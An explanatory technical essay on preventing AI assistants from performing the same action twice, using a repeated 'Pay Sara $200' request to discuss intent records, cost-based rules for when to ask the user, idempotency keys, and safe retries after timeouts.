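Stronger models need less help if they know the rule that each step should happen once. With reasoning turned on and only the conversation to go by, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in all 32 conversations when the instructions stated that rule, and in 16 of 32 when they didn't. The rule also defines in advance what a bare repeat means, and nobody has defined that for a user who writes "Pay Sara $200" twice.

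Blocking works only if the software matches each request to the right step. When another model reworded the requests, correct matches fell from 100% to about 98%, and the success rate with blocking fell from 100% to 78%. If the software matches a new request to a finished step, it reports that the work is already done, and the agent never carries out the new request.

In these experiments, a step counted as done only when the agent's action produced a valid receipt, regardless of what the agent claimed. The instructions in *CarryOn* (2026), a method for deciding what an agent should keep in its context, have a similar rule: an agent's earlier statement "does not certify whether that work is pending or completed".

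### The fields of a request record

Some current systems keep very short records. The task ledger in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, has four fields: an ID, a description, an owner and a status. That is enough to hand out work, but it doesn't show which message asked for a task or what proves that it is finished. An assistant that handles payments needs at least these fields:

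| Field | What it holds | Example at 10:01 |
|---|---|---|
| Source messages | Every message that asked for this result | The 10:00 message |
| Intent | The result the user wants | Sara gets $200 |
| Details | Current values and the ones they replaced | Sara's account, $200 |
| Status | How far the action has got | Done |
| Receipt | The service's proof | The bank's reference number |
| Time | When the user asked, and when the assistant acted | Asked 10:00, paid 10:01 |

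The assistant should keep one record per intent rather than per message. If the 10:02 message repeats the earlier request, the assistant adds it to that request's source messages and checks the status for anything left to do. If the message is about a second ticket, the assistant creates a new record with an empty receipt, even though the recipient and amount are the same.

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system much like this. It links each operation to the exact words the user wrote to request it. A request to repeat something starts a new operation even if the details are identical, and one tool call can complete only one operation, so the first receipt can't count toward the second ticket.

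For payments, though, their system starts new operations too easily. An operation keeps its "complete" mark in the next turn only if its description and its links to the user's words are exactly the same, so an operation with a paraphrased description counts as new. Fetching a weather forecast twice does no harm, but if the assistant read "She's still waiting for her money" as a new payment operation, it could pay Sara twice.

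The details field should keep replaced values as well as current ones. *StateWise* (2026) does this for instructions, keeping one list of current instructions and another of those the user has revoked or replaced. If the user changed $200 to $150 and then wrote "Pay Sara $200" again, the assistant can see from the old values that the last message may be restoring the original amount.

The record should also show which version of the details each attempt used. *Richard*, a prototype voice assistant (Chen, 2026), numbers these versions. In one test, a change arrived while the assistant was working. The system saved it as version 2, let the current attempt finish with version 1, and waited for confirmation before trying again. If a user changes a payment to $150 while the assistant is sending $200, a record like this shows that the assistant sent $200. Cancelling a task in Chen's system doesn't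 undo changes already made elsewhere, so somebody may still need to reverse a payment after the task is cancelled.

The record needs more statuses than "done" and "not done". For example, a payment that the assistant sent without getting a reply needs a different status from one that the bank rejected. The harness should store the record, along with any idempotency key for the call, outside the model's context so that it survives a restart or a summary of the conversation.

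If the assistant doesn't know whether the 10:02 message belongs to the first payment or starts a second, it should save the message without attaching it to either, because a wrong guess in the record will later look like a fact. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, wrongly marking a single step as done was enough to make the whole conversation fail.

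## Choosing between acting, holding back and asking

Suppose the bank's records show that Sara received $200 at 10:01, and the user's second "Pay Sara $200" arrives at 10:02. The assistant can pay her again, hold back and tell the user that the first payment went through, or ask what the user meant.

### The cost of each choice

Let p be the probability that the message is a re-ask, which the assistant estimates from the wording, the timing and the earlier result. Let D be the loss from a duplicate, O the loss from an omission, and q the loss from asking a question, assuming for now that the answer settles whether the message is a re-ask.

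| | Cost if it's a re-ask | Cost if it's a new request | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | D | 0 | pD |
| Hold back | 0 | O | (1 − p)O |
| Ask | q | q | q |

Asking has the lowest expected loss when q is less than both pD and (1 − p)O, that is, when p is between q/D and 1 − q/O.

For the payment, suppose the harm of a question is 1, that of a duplicate is 40 and that of an omission is 10. These figures are invented, like the probabilities below. A duplicate is worse because the user has to notice it and get the money back from Sara, while an omission mostly means that Sara waits longer. The assistant should then ask whenever p is between 0.025 and 0.9. It has to be 97.5% sure that the request is new before it pays without asking, but only 90% sure that it is a re-ask before it holds back without asking.

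The earlier worked example gave four values of p, depending on whether the user had seen "Done" and whether the message contained "another":

| Evidence | p | Act | Hold back | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw "Done", no "another" | 67% | 26.8 | 3.3 | 1 | Ask |
| Didn't see "Done", no "another" | 96% | 38.4 | 0.4 | 1 | Hold back |
| Saw "Done", "another" | 1% | 0.4 | 9.9 | 1 | Act |
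| Didn't see "Done", "another" | 12% | 4.8 | 8.8 | 1 | Ask |

In the last row, the user probably wants a second payment, but the assistant should still ask because there is a 12% chance of a mistake that costs 40.

When the user says "Tell me a joke" twice, an unwanted second joke might carry a penalty of 0.1, withholding a wanted one might carry 0.5, and a question still carries 1. The assistant should never ask, because the question would annoy the user more than either mistake. It should tell another joke unless p is above about 0.83, where 0.1p becomes larger than 0.5(1 − p).

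The assistant should never ask if the loss from asking is greater than DO/(D + O). That limit is the expected loss from either acting or holding back when the two are equal, at p = O/(D + O). It is 8 for the payment and about 0.08 for the joke. For a cup of coffee with D = 2 and O = 1, it is about 0.67, so an assistant that asks about Sara's second $200 can reasonably order a second coffee, or decline to, without asking.

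### Where the rule comes from

The rule is a version of one that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published in 1999. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open in Outlook and offered to put meetings in the calendar. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this help.

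Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: the program acts or doesn't, and the user wants it to or doesn't. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are both straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants the action. The program should act when that probability is above the point where the lines cross. Asking, which is usually better than an unwanted action and worse than a wanted one, adds a third line. That gives two thresholds, and the program should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them and act above the higher one. For Sara's payment, the probability that the user wants the action is 1 − p, so the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.975.

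The values LookOut assigned to outcomes could change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should need a higher probability that the user wants the window before it acts. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. A payment assistant could offer a similar setting, such as always asking before a second payment above $100.

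When a user didn't answer, LookOut waited for a while, longer if the user was likely to want the help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A payment assistant that gets no answer has to either make the payment or hold back. With the costs above, holding back is the better choice whenever p is over 0.2. Silence should also raise p somewhat, since a user who was waiting for a second payment would have a reason to reply.

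### Estimating what a question is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement from learning something before acting. In the first row of the table above, the assistant's best choice without asking has a loss of 3.3. A reliable answer reduces that loss to zero, so the answer is worth 3.3, or 2.3 after subtracting 1 for asking the question.

That calculation is easy with two readings and known penalties. Several studies from 2026 use language models to estimate the value of a question when there are many possible intents. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. The model then considers yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, predicts the possible answers to each, and re-estimates the probabilities given each answer. The agent asks the question with the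 highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking it. If no question's value exceeds its penalty, the agent acts.

Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on several tasks. In a guessing game, the agent identified one of 100 animals for 1 point or diagnosed one of 15 diseases for 10 points. In a flight task, it saw five of a user's past choices and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. In a shopping task, it had to buy the right product from a request with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt". They compared this approach with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, followed a prompt to ask when unsure, or kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

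The value-of-information method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the alternatives for each cost and left their own method alone. These are its scores in the guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
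| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the method lost more points by asking questions than it gained from the answers, so it did worse than an agent that never asked, which would have scored 0. Poor probability estimates may be part of the reason. The models' stated probabilities matched reality fairly well for animals but less well for diseases, which accounted for most of the points.

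### When the user can correct the assistant

Dong and colleagues' agent gets one chance to act. In an ordinary conversation, the user can easily correct a wrong action by replying "no, the other one", so the assistant has less need to ask first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that accounts for this by simulating the user's reaction to an action as well as the user's answer to a question. It asks only if asking first has the higher expected value.

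One of their tests used ambiguous factual questions from a set of 2,000, with a language model playing the user. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell too. With the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, every other method had more of both. In the version without corrections, two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy with GPT-5.4-mini, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

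In the other test, an agent cooked in a simulated kitchen for a user with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users it had been given examples of and 56.0% for new users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked scored about 6 percentage points lower than REVOIR.

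GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised its reasoning effort without giving it their method. They suggest that it spent the extra effort improving its answer to whichever interpretation it had picked. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that reasons for longer will notice when it should check with the user.

Wrongly holding back a repeated payment is much easier to correct than wrongly sending one. Suppose the assistant replies, "Sara got your $200 at 10:01, so I haven't sent any more. Reply 'another' to send a second $200." If the user reads this at once and did want a second payment, they only have to send a one-word reply and wait a little longer. Say that reduces O from 10 to 2. In the 67% case, the expected loss from holding back is now about 0.7, which is less than the loss from asking. In the 12% case it is about 1.8, so the assistant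 should still ask. With these figures, holding back with an explanation is better than asking whenever p is above 0.5.

This works less well if the user puts the phone away after the second message. Real people also give less helpful corrections than simulated ones. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 people play a manager who knew facts that a planning agent lacked, such as that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would fix it. When a language model played the manager, 7% of replies did this. REVOIR's results come from simulated users, so they may overstate how much an agent can learn by acting first and waiting for a correction.

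### Recognizing which uncertainty matters

An assistant may be certain how to make a payment without knowing whether the user wants it. A single confidence score combines these two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates them by having models report two scores at every step, one for confidence in the next action and one for how much the request leaves open. The agent must ask the user for clarification if the second score reaches 0.5.

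Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which had a detail removed. Performance was measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if an agent asks about most of the vague requests and few of the clear ones. Using two numbers instead of a single confidence score raised F1 by about 0.28 on average across the five models. On the shopping tasks, though, GLM-4.7 reached 0.76 and GPT-5.1 only 0.15, because GPT-5.1 asked about only roughly a tenth of the vague requests.

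The extra reporting slightly lowered the average success rate across all the benchmarks, from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with Matsnev's method. In some of the failures, the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was vague and little on the task.

GPT-5.1 was also overconfident on every benchmark, whichever method it used. Overconfidence can make a threshold rule choose the wrong action. If an assistant puts p at 2% when it is really 20%, it pays without asking, at an expected cost of 8 instead of 1.

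Newer models still have trouble working out what to ask. Tang and colleagues tested four of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on 43 planning tasks in which only a simulated manager knew some of the facts. Some of these facts changed the best plan. Others looked just as important but made no difference, such as a deadline for a vehicle that would be back in time anyway. The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered.

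Without the missing facts, the models' first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had everything from the start. A repeated payment is a much simpler problem because the assistant needs only one fact, but any question it asks still has to get that fact from the user. If it asks "Is this for the concert?", the user might say yes about either payment, and the assistant would still not know how many to make.

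### The case against asking often

People stop reading questions that are nearly always unnecessary. Hospitals call this alert fatigue. Prescribing software warns doctors when they order a drug the patient already has on order, but they often intended both orders, such as a regular dose and an extra one to use as needed. Doctors who see many such warnings get used to dismissing them and may then dismiss one about a real duplicate.

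The same habit would undermine a payment assistant. If one user in ten taps "Yes" without reading, the expected loss from asking in the 67% case is 1 for the question plus 0.1 × 26.8 for the duplicates, or about 3.7. The expected loss from holding back is 3.3, so asking, which looked like the best choice, is now worse than holding back.

Answers can also be wrong for other reasons. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of assistants that remember users' preferences, models a question as having a fixed penalty and an answer that is sometimes false. If 5% of answers about Sara's payment were wrong in either direction, the range of p in which asking is worthwhile would shrink from 0.025–0.9 to about 0.04–0.74. The assistant should also weigh the answer against its other evidence. If the user taps "another payment" half a second after the question appears, they may not have read the question.

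Questions can also distract the assistant. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service agents vague instructions and a second model that could ask the user questions. As they raised the limit on questions, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then leveled off or fell, which they attribute to redundant exchanges cluttering the agent's context. But the success rate kept improving up to a limit of about 16 questions, so the result is a reason to avoid very frequent questions and hardly a reason to avoid asking one about a payment.

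The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their task. For a payment, the best time to ask is usually straight away, while the user is still looking at the conversation. If the assistant waits an hour before asking about the 10:02 message, the user has to remember what they meant.

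Supporters of asking can reply that these are arguments for better-chosen questions. Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask only when the answer was likely to reveal the user's goal. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained, larger model asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. The timing of the questions wouldn't suit payments, because the questioning model doesn't decide whether to ask until the agent has used a tool, and by then Sara would have the second $200.

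The cost rule can also account for fatigue. If each needless question makes the user less likely to read the next one, q includes more than the few seconds it takes to answer, and the assistant should save its questions for cases where a mistake would be serious. With q at 3 instead of 1, the range in which it asks about Sara's payment narrows to 0.075–0.7, which still contains the 67% and 12% cases.

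### Wording the question

Asking "Do you want me to pay Sara $200?" doesn't help the assistant tell a repeated request from a new one, because a user following up on the first payment and a user who wants a second will both say yes. "Are you sure?" has the same problem. Neither question tells the user that a payment has already gone through, which may be all they wanted to know.

A better question states what the assistant did and when, then offers the two readings:

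> I paid Sara $200 at 10:01. Do you want to send her another $200, or were you checking on that payment?

The first sentence answers the user who was only checking, and they can ignore the rest. The second states how the readings differ. The assistant should write "I paid" only if it has the bank's confirmation.

Buttons should describe the result, such as "Send another $200" and "No, one payment is enough". Somebody who taps quickly is more likely to notice a mistake on a button that mentions another $200 than on one that says "Yes". Typed replies need more care because they may be too short to be clear. People's messages in Tang and colleagues' study averaged only 24 characters, and a "yes" to an either-or question doesn't show which option the person meant. The assistant should hold back until it has a clear answer.

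Offering two readings also lets the user reply with a third. If the user answers "she says she hasn't got it", the message was a complaint, and the assistant should look into the first payment before discussing a second.

### Receipts that prevent re-asks

A good receipt can make the question unnecessary. "Done" doesn't tell the user which Sara received the money, how much it was or when it will arrive. Compare:

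> I paid Sara Khan $200 from your checking account at 10:01. The bank says it should reach her by Wednesday.

A user with this message has less reason to chase the payment on Monday, even if Sara is with them and hasn't received it. If the money went to the wrong Sara, the full name lets the user spot the mistake before sending the request again. The receipt should also include the bank's reference number, which the user can quote if the money doesn't arrive. It still has to be short, because it can prevent a repeated request only if the user reads it.

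LookOut handled appointments similarly. After creating one, it read the details aloud and left it on the screen for the user to change or save. A payment is harder to change once sent, so an assistant may need to show the details of a large one beforehand as well as afterwards.

### What developers' published rules require

The companies that build the models have published general rules on when to check with a person. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). It also lists controlling side effects as a way to limit the damage from mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent should fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on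 the real world.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models advises special caution about potentially destructive actions, and says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. It also warns that waiting for people can waste a lot of time, and suggests making choices clear and reversible so that work can continue.

Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct for AI models in September 2026. The company wants it to guide how models are developed from 2027 onward (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bans certain actions outright, and Microsoft is asking for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Under the draft, models must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal,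 September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

In terms of the cost rule, OpenAI's advice on clarifying questions is mostly about p, the doubt over what the user meant, and Anthropic's is mostly about D, the harm a wrong action would do. An assistant needs both for the second "Pay Sara $200", because the request is clear if read on its own and the payment isn't destructive in the way deleting a database is. Under Microsoft's draft, if a payment requires the user's approval and the user never replies, the assistant would have to leave the payment unmade, even if it was fairly sure the user wanted it.

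## Giving each intended action one identifier

An assistant can correctly decide to pay Sara once and still pay her twice if the bank's reply gets lost and the harness resends the call. An idempotency key prevents this, because a bank that supports keys makes at most one payment per key, however many copies of the call arrive.

### What the service does with a key

The caller makes the key, and the service stores it. In *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe recommends a long random string and advises against using personal details such as email addresses. A readable key like "sara-200" is also easy to guess. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, warn that attackers could use guessed keys to fetch other customers' saved responses.

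Jena and Dalal's document is a draft standard for sending keys over the web, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). This version expired in April 2026, and the IETF regards such drafts as work in progress, but the rules are close to what Stripe already does. The table uses API v1, the older of Stripe's two sets of calls, which still covers most of Stripe's services.

| Call that arrives | Stripe, API v1 | Jena and Dalal's draft |
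|---|---|---|
| First call with this key | Runs it and saves the response | Runs it |
| Same key and details, first call finished | Returns the saved response | Returns the earlier result |
| Same key, first call still running | Returns error 409 | Returns error 409 |
| Same key, different details | Returns an error | Returns error 422 |
| Same key, after Stripe has deleted it | Runs it as a new call | Each service sets its own expiry rule |

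A service can detect changed details by storing a fingerprint of the first call, such as a checksum of all or selected fields. If a retry of Sara's payment is for $250 instead of $200, the service rejects it. An assistant that means to change the amount needs a new key. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the assistant should first make sure the original payment didn't succeed and isn't still running.

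Payment companies use error 409 in different ways. At Stripe, it can mean that the first call is still running, so the caller should wait and retry with the same key. Primer's *Idempotency Key* describes a different rule, under which a 409 means that the first call has already succeeded. An agent that treated every 409 as a failure and retried with a new key could pay Sara twice at either company.

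Once a call has started running, Stripe's API v1 saves the response even if it is an error. If Sara's payment fails because the account is short of money, retrying with the old key returns the same error even after the user tops up the account. The assistant needs a new key to try again, and can safely make one because the first payment failed. After a 500 error, which is a fault on Stripe's side, a new key isn't safe because the payment may have gone through. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, the newer API instead tries the failed work again when a key is repeated, and returns an updated response.

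Keys also expire. Stripe's API v1 may delete them after 24 hours, while v2 recognizes them for 30 days. If the harness sends Sara's payment on Monday, gets no reply and tries again on Wednesday with the same key, v1 may treat the second call as a new payment. Making a new key on Wednesday would be just as risky. Stripe tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened to the first call.

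The harness also has to put the key where each service requires it. Jena and Dalal list several companies that use a header (a labeled line sent with the call) named "Idempotency-Key". PayPal's header is named "PayPal-Request-Id", and Square recommends putting the key in the body of the call. A service that doesn't support keys may ignore the header and make the payment twice.

### Random keys and content hashes

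Keys work only if every retry of a payment carries the same key and every new payment carries a different one.

If a harness makes a new random key for every attempt, the bank treats a retried payment request as a new one and pays twice. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* says that most teams make mistakes in generating keys, and gives random identifiers made at retry time as an example. Random keys are fine if the harness makes one before the first attempt, saves it and reuses it for retries.

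Another method is to compute the key from the call itself with a hash, a function that turns any text into a short string and always gives the same string for the same text. The harness doesn't have to save anything, because hashing "pay Sara $200" again produces the same key. But paying her $200 for a second concert ticket also produces that key. Stripe would return the saved response from the first payment, so the assistant would see a success message and might tell the user it had sent another $200, even though Sara would still be owed for one ticket.

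Amazon points out in its guide to safe retries, quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis, that a customer who sends two identical requests to rent a server may want two identical servers. It prefers that the customer send an identifier that makes the intent clear.

Content hashes can also fail on retries when a language model writes the calls. *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes an agent that reads the timeout error and writes a new call, which may differ slightly from the first. If the memo changes from "concert ticket" to "ticket for concert", the hashes differ and the bank pays twice.

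A developer can leave the memo out of the hash. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system in which every tool has a list of the fields that make up its key. For Sara's payments, these might be the recipient and the amount. But if the user writes "ticket 1" in one memo and "ticket 2" in the other, only the memo distinguishes the two payments, and leaving it out blocks the second.

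### Adding the time to the hash

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, add the time to the hash:

key = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket)

The payload is the content of the call, and the time bucket is the time rounded down to a fixed interval. The interval's length isn't specified, so suppose it is ten minutes. Payments at 10:01 and 10:04 fall in the same bucket and share a key, so the bank blocks the second even if the user wanted both. A call at 10:09 and its retry at 10:11 fall in different buckets. If the software recomputes the key for the retry, it gets a new one, and the bank may pay twice.

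The chance of each mistake depends on the gap between the calls. If the first call comes at a random point in a ten-minute bucket, a retry two minutes later has a 20% chance of landing in the next bucket and getting a new key. A genuine second payment after the same gap has an 80% chance of getting the old key. With one-hour buckets, these figures become about 3% and 97%. Longer buckets protect more retries but block more real payments, because the formula can't distinguish a retry from a second payment.

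Short buckets work better if retries come quickly. Suppose the harness retries after five seconds, and users always take at least a minute to ask for another payment. With one-minute buckets, the bank never blocks a second payment the user asked for, but about 8% of retries still get a new key.

Saving the key fixes the problem with retries. In Mansoor and colleagues' algorithm, the software around the tool receives one key and uses it for both the first call and its own retry, so a retry at 10:11 would be safe. It would be unsafe again if the model wrote the call a second time and the software computed another key. Payments at 10:01 and 10:04 would share a key whether or not the key is saved.

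Mansoor and colleagues tested their method in a simulator with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator sometimes reported a timeout for an action that had gone through, hid a recent change, or carried out only part of an action. At the highest fault level, the probability of a timeout was 35%.

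One agent retried after an error without checking anything or using keys. The other used the full method. After an unclear result, its software checked whether the action had taken effect, and retried with the key only if it hadn't. Each agent did each task 25 times at each fault level, for 300 runs in total. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate:

| Task and method | Low faults | Medium faults | High faults |
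|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, retry without checking | 20% | 44% | 72% |
| Customer, full method | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| Invoice, retry without checking | 32% | 52% | 76% |
| Invoice, full method | 0% | 16% | 20% |

The drop in duplicates was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. On the customer task at high faults, the share of successful runs also rose from 64% to 100%. Those successful runs include some with duplicates, and the paper's stated condition for success requires only that the customer is active and has an activation time, regardless of how many welcome messages were sent.

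Most of the benefit seems to come from checking. In a separate set of runs on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time and produced duplicates in about 20% of runs. The full method did slightly worse, with 72% success and 28% duplicates, while retrying without checking led to 58% success and 42% duplicates. Mansoor and colleagues didn't test keys alone. Both tasks also require each action exactly once, so the experiment didn't cover cases where the formula would block a second payment that the user wanted.

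### Keys from the plan or from the intent

The tianpan.co post recommends building the key from the call's place in the agent's plan, for example "run 12, step 4, pay". If the model rewords the memo on a retry, the key stays the same. If the plan has separate steps for Sara's two tickets, the calls get different keys even though they are identical.

The harness should save the whole call along with the key and resend that call when it retries. Stripe rejects a reused key if the call's details have changed, so rewording the memo would make an otherwise safe retry fail.

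Position keys depend on what counts as a run. If every user message starts a new run, a user who writes "Pay Sara $200" again at 10:02 to follow up on the first payment gets a new key, and the bank pays twice if the assistant acts on the message. AWS's recipe for agents hashes the workflow ID, the type of task and the content of the call. It has the same weakness if each message starts a new workflow. If the workflow is the whole conversation, it gives both tickets the same key.

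A better time to make the key is when the assistant accepts the user's intent. The harness can add an identifier to the record it creates for that intent, before it calls the bank. In Sara's case:

1. At 10:00 the assistant accepts an intent to pay Sara $200. The harness creates a record with a random key and saves the call.
2. The bank's reply gets lost, so the harness sends the saved call again with the same key.
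3. At 10:02 the user repeats the request. If it is a re-ask, the assistant adds the message to the existing record, and any further attempt uses the old key.
4. If the user wants to pay for a second ticket, the harness creates another record with its own key.

Stripe suggests something similar for online shops, which can derive the key from the shopping cart's ID. A customer who presses "Pay" twice submits the same cart and pays once. If they buy the same things again next week, they have a new cart and therefore a new key, so the shop treats it as a new purchase.

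The two $200 payments show how the methods differ:

| How the harness makes the key | Retry of the first payment | Genuine second payment two minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| At random for each attempt | New key, may pay twice | New key, pays correctly |
| Hash of the content | Same key if the model writes the same call | Same key, blocks the payment |
| Hash with a ten-minute bucket | Same key 80% of the time after two minutes | Same key 80% of the time |
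| Position in the plan | Same key if the step keeps its number | New key if it is a separate step |
| Fixed when the assistant accepts the intent | Same key | New key if the assistant recognizes the new intent |

An intent may need more than one key. If the first payment definitely failed and Stripe's API v1 would keep returning the saved error, the harness has to make another key for the same intent. It can keep the intent's identifier and number the keys, as in "intent 17, try 2". It should make a new key only once it knows that the previous try had no effect.

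Redelivery can also create two records for one message. Suppose the user's phone sends the 10:00 message twice and two copies of the harness process it at the same time. Each would find no record, create one and pay Sara. A database can prevent this by rejecting a second record with the same message ID, so only one copy of the harness goes ahead. This works only if the phone gives both deliveries the same ID.

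### Matching similar calls

An agent may also decide to do the same thing twice, for example by emailing Sara about the tickets in step 3 of its plan and again in step 9. Position keys treat these as separate actions. The tianpan.co post suggests comparing each new call with recent ones. A model turns each call into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software computes how close the lists are, with 1 for a perfect match. The post gives thresholds of about 0.9 for nearly identical calls and 0.85 for calls with equivalent intent.

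Comparing calls by similarity can't separate a retry from a second payment. An intentional second payment of $200 to Sara is an identical call, so it gets a similarity score of 1, while a retry with a reworded memo might score 0.95. Any threshold low enough to catch the retry also catches the second payment. Regular payments have the same problem if the software compares calls over a long period, since this month's rent payment looks just like last month's.

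The post proposes similarity only as a backup, with the agent asking for confirmation when a call scores above the threshold. Asking is reasonable for an email or a payment because it may prevent a serious mistake. If the software blocked the call without asking, Sara's second ticket would go unpaid. To avoid needless questions, the software should skip the comparison for any payment the user has already confirmed they intend.

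### What the Model Context Protocol promises

Many assistants use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to find and call them. A developer can set an MCP tool's "idempotentHint" to true to indicate that calling the tool again with the same arguments "will have no additional effect on its environment". The default is false.

The label is a hint, and the protocol doesn't guarantee its accuracy. A client shouldn't rely on hints from a server it doesn't trust. In a post about these labels, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) give "Safe to retry on failure" as an example of how a client might use this one. They also say that anything that depends on a label being true should be enforced elsewhere, such as in the software that runs the tools.

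The hint also describes a tool rather than a particular call. It suits a tool that sets the volume to a given level, such as 5. A payment tool that takes only a recipient and an amount shouldn't have the hint, because a second call with the same arguments should be able to pay Sara again. A developer can solve this by adding a key to the tool's arguments. The hint is then accurate, because repeating a call with the same key has no further effect, and a second payment uses a different key and so has different arguments. The harness should fill in the key, since a model might generate a new one when it retries.

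MCP has no standard field for such an identifier. In March 2026, MarlzRana (2026), in *wip*, proposed adding a field to one of the protocol's software kits. A maintainer closed the proposal the same day, explaining that the specification had no such field and that the protocol's developers had left keys for a future proposal, which nobody had yet filed. The specification's July 2026 version still lacks the field, and Akuma (2026), in *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS*, notes that the new version doesn't make side effects safe to retry.

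### When the assistant misjudges the intent

Suppose the bank paid Sara at 10:01 and the 10:02 message repeats the request for that payment. If the assistant mistakes it for a new request, the harness creates a new key and the bank pays Sara again. Both payments have valid keys, so the bank has no reason to reject either.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the user wants to pay for a second ticket but the assistant reuses the first key, the bank returns the saved response from 10:01, and Sara doesn't receive the second payment. Stripe marks such responses with the header "Idempotent-Replayed: true". The harness should pass this header to the model, so the assistant tells the user about the 10:01 payment instead of reporting a new one.

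In Jena and Dalal's draft, a caller can send a key to indicate that the user intends "to only perform this action once". The bank can enforce that instruction, but it can't see the conversation, so it can't check whether the caller understood the user. The assistant has to decide whether the 10:02 message expresses a new intent before the harness can choose the right key.

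## Deciding whether to retry when a service does not answer

Suppose the harness sends the bank a request at 10:01 to pay Sara $200 and stops waiting for a reply 30 seconds later. This timeout doesn't show that the payment failed. The request may never have reached the bank, the bank may have paid Sara but its reply got lost, or the bank may still be processing the payment. A payment that goes through after the harness has stopped waiting is called a late commit.

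A caller may get a "deadline exceeded" error even though the change it asked for succeeded, according to *Status Codes*, the error list for gRPC, a system that programs use to call each other. A 500 error also leaves it unclear whether the change succeeded.

The assistant should resend the call only if the first one never ran. The natural way to find out is a read-back, a query that checks whether an earlier action took effect, such as a request for the account's recent payments. If Sara's $200 payment is listed, the assistant has nothing left to do. If it isn't, the bank may have lost the call or may not have processed it yet.

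### Why checking can't rule out a second payment

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking solves this problem if a call can stay in progress indefinitely and the service doesn't accept idempotency keys. Suppose an assistant acts only on what it can observe and always gets Sara paid within ten minutes of a timeout if the first call never runs.

1. Suppose the bank never received the first call. Sara gets nothing unless the assistant sends another, so it does this at some point in the ten minutes, say after four.
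2. Now suppose that the first call is stuck in a queue for an hour instead. Four minutes after the timeout, the assistant has seen exactly what it saw before: a timeout, and a list of payments without Sara's.
3. Since it has the same evidence, it does the same thing and sends a second call, which the bank processes.
4. An hour later the first call leaves the queue, and Sara has $400.

The ten minutes could be any length of time. In Li's notation, if an assistant always finishes within time T and uses a read-back that lags by λ, it causes a duplicate whenever the first call takes effect more than T + λ after the timeout.

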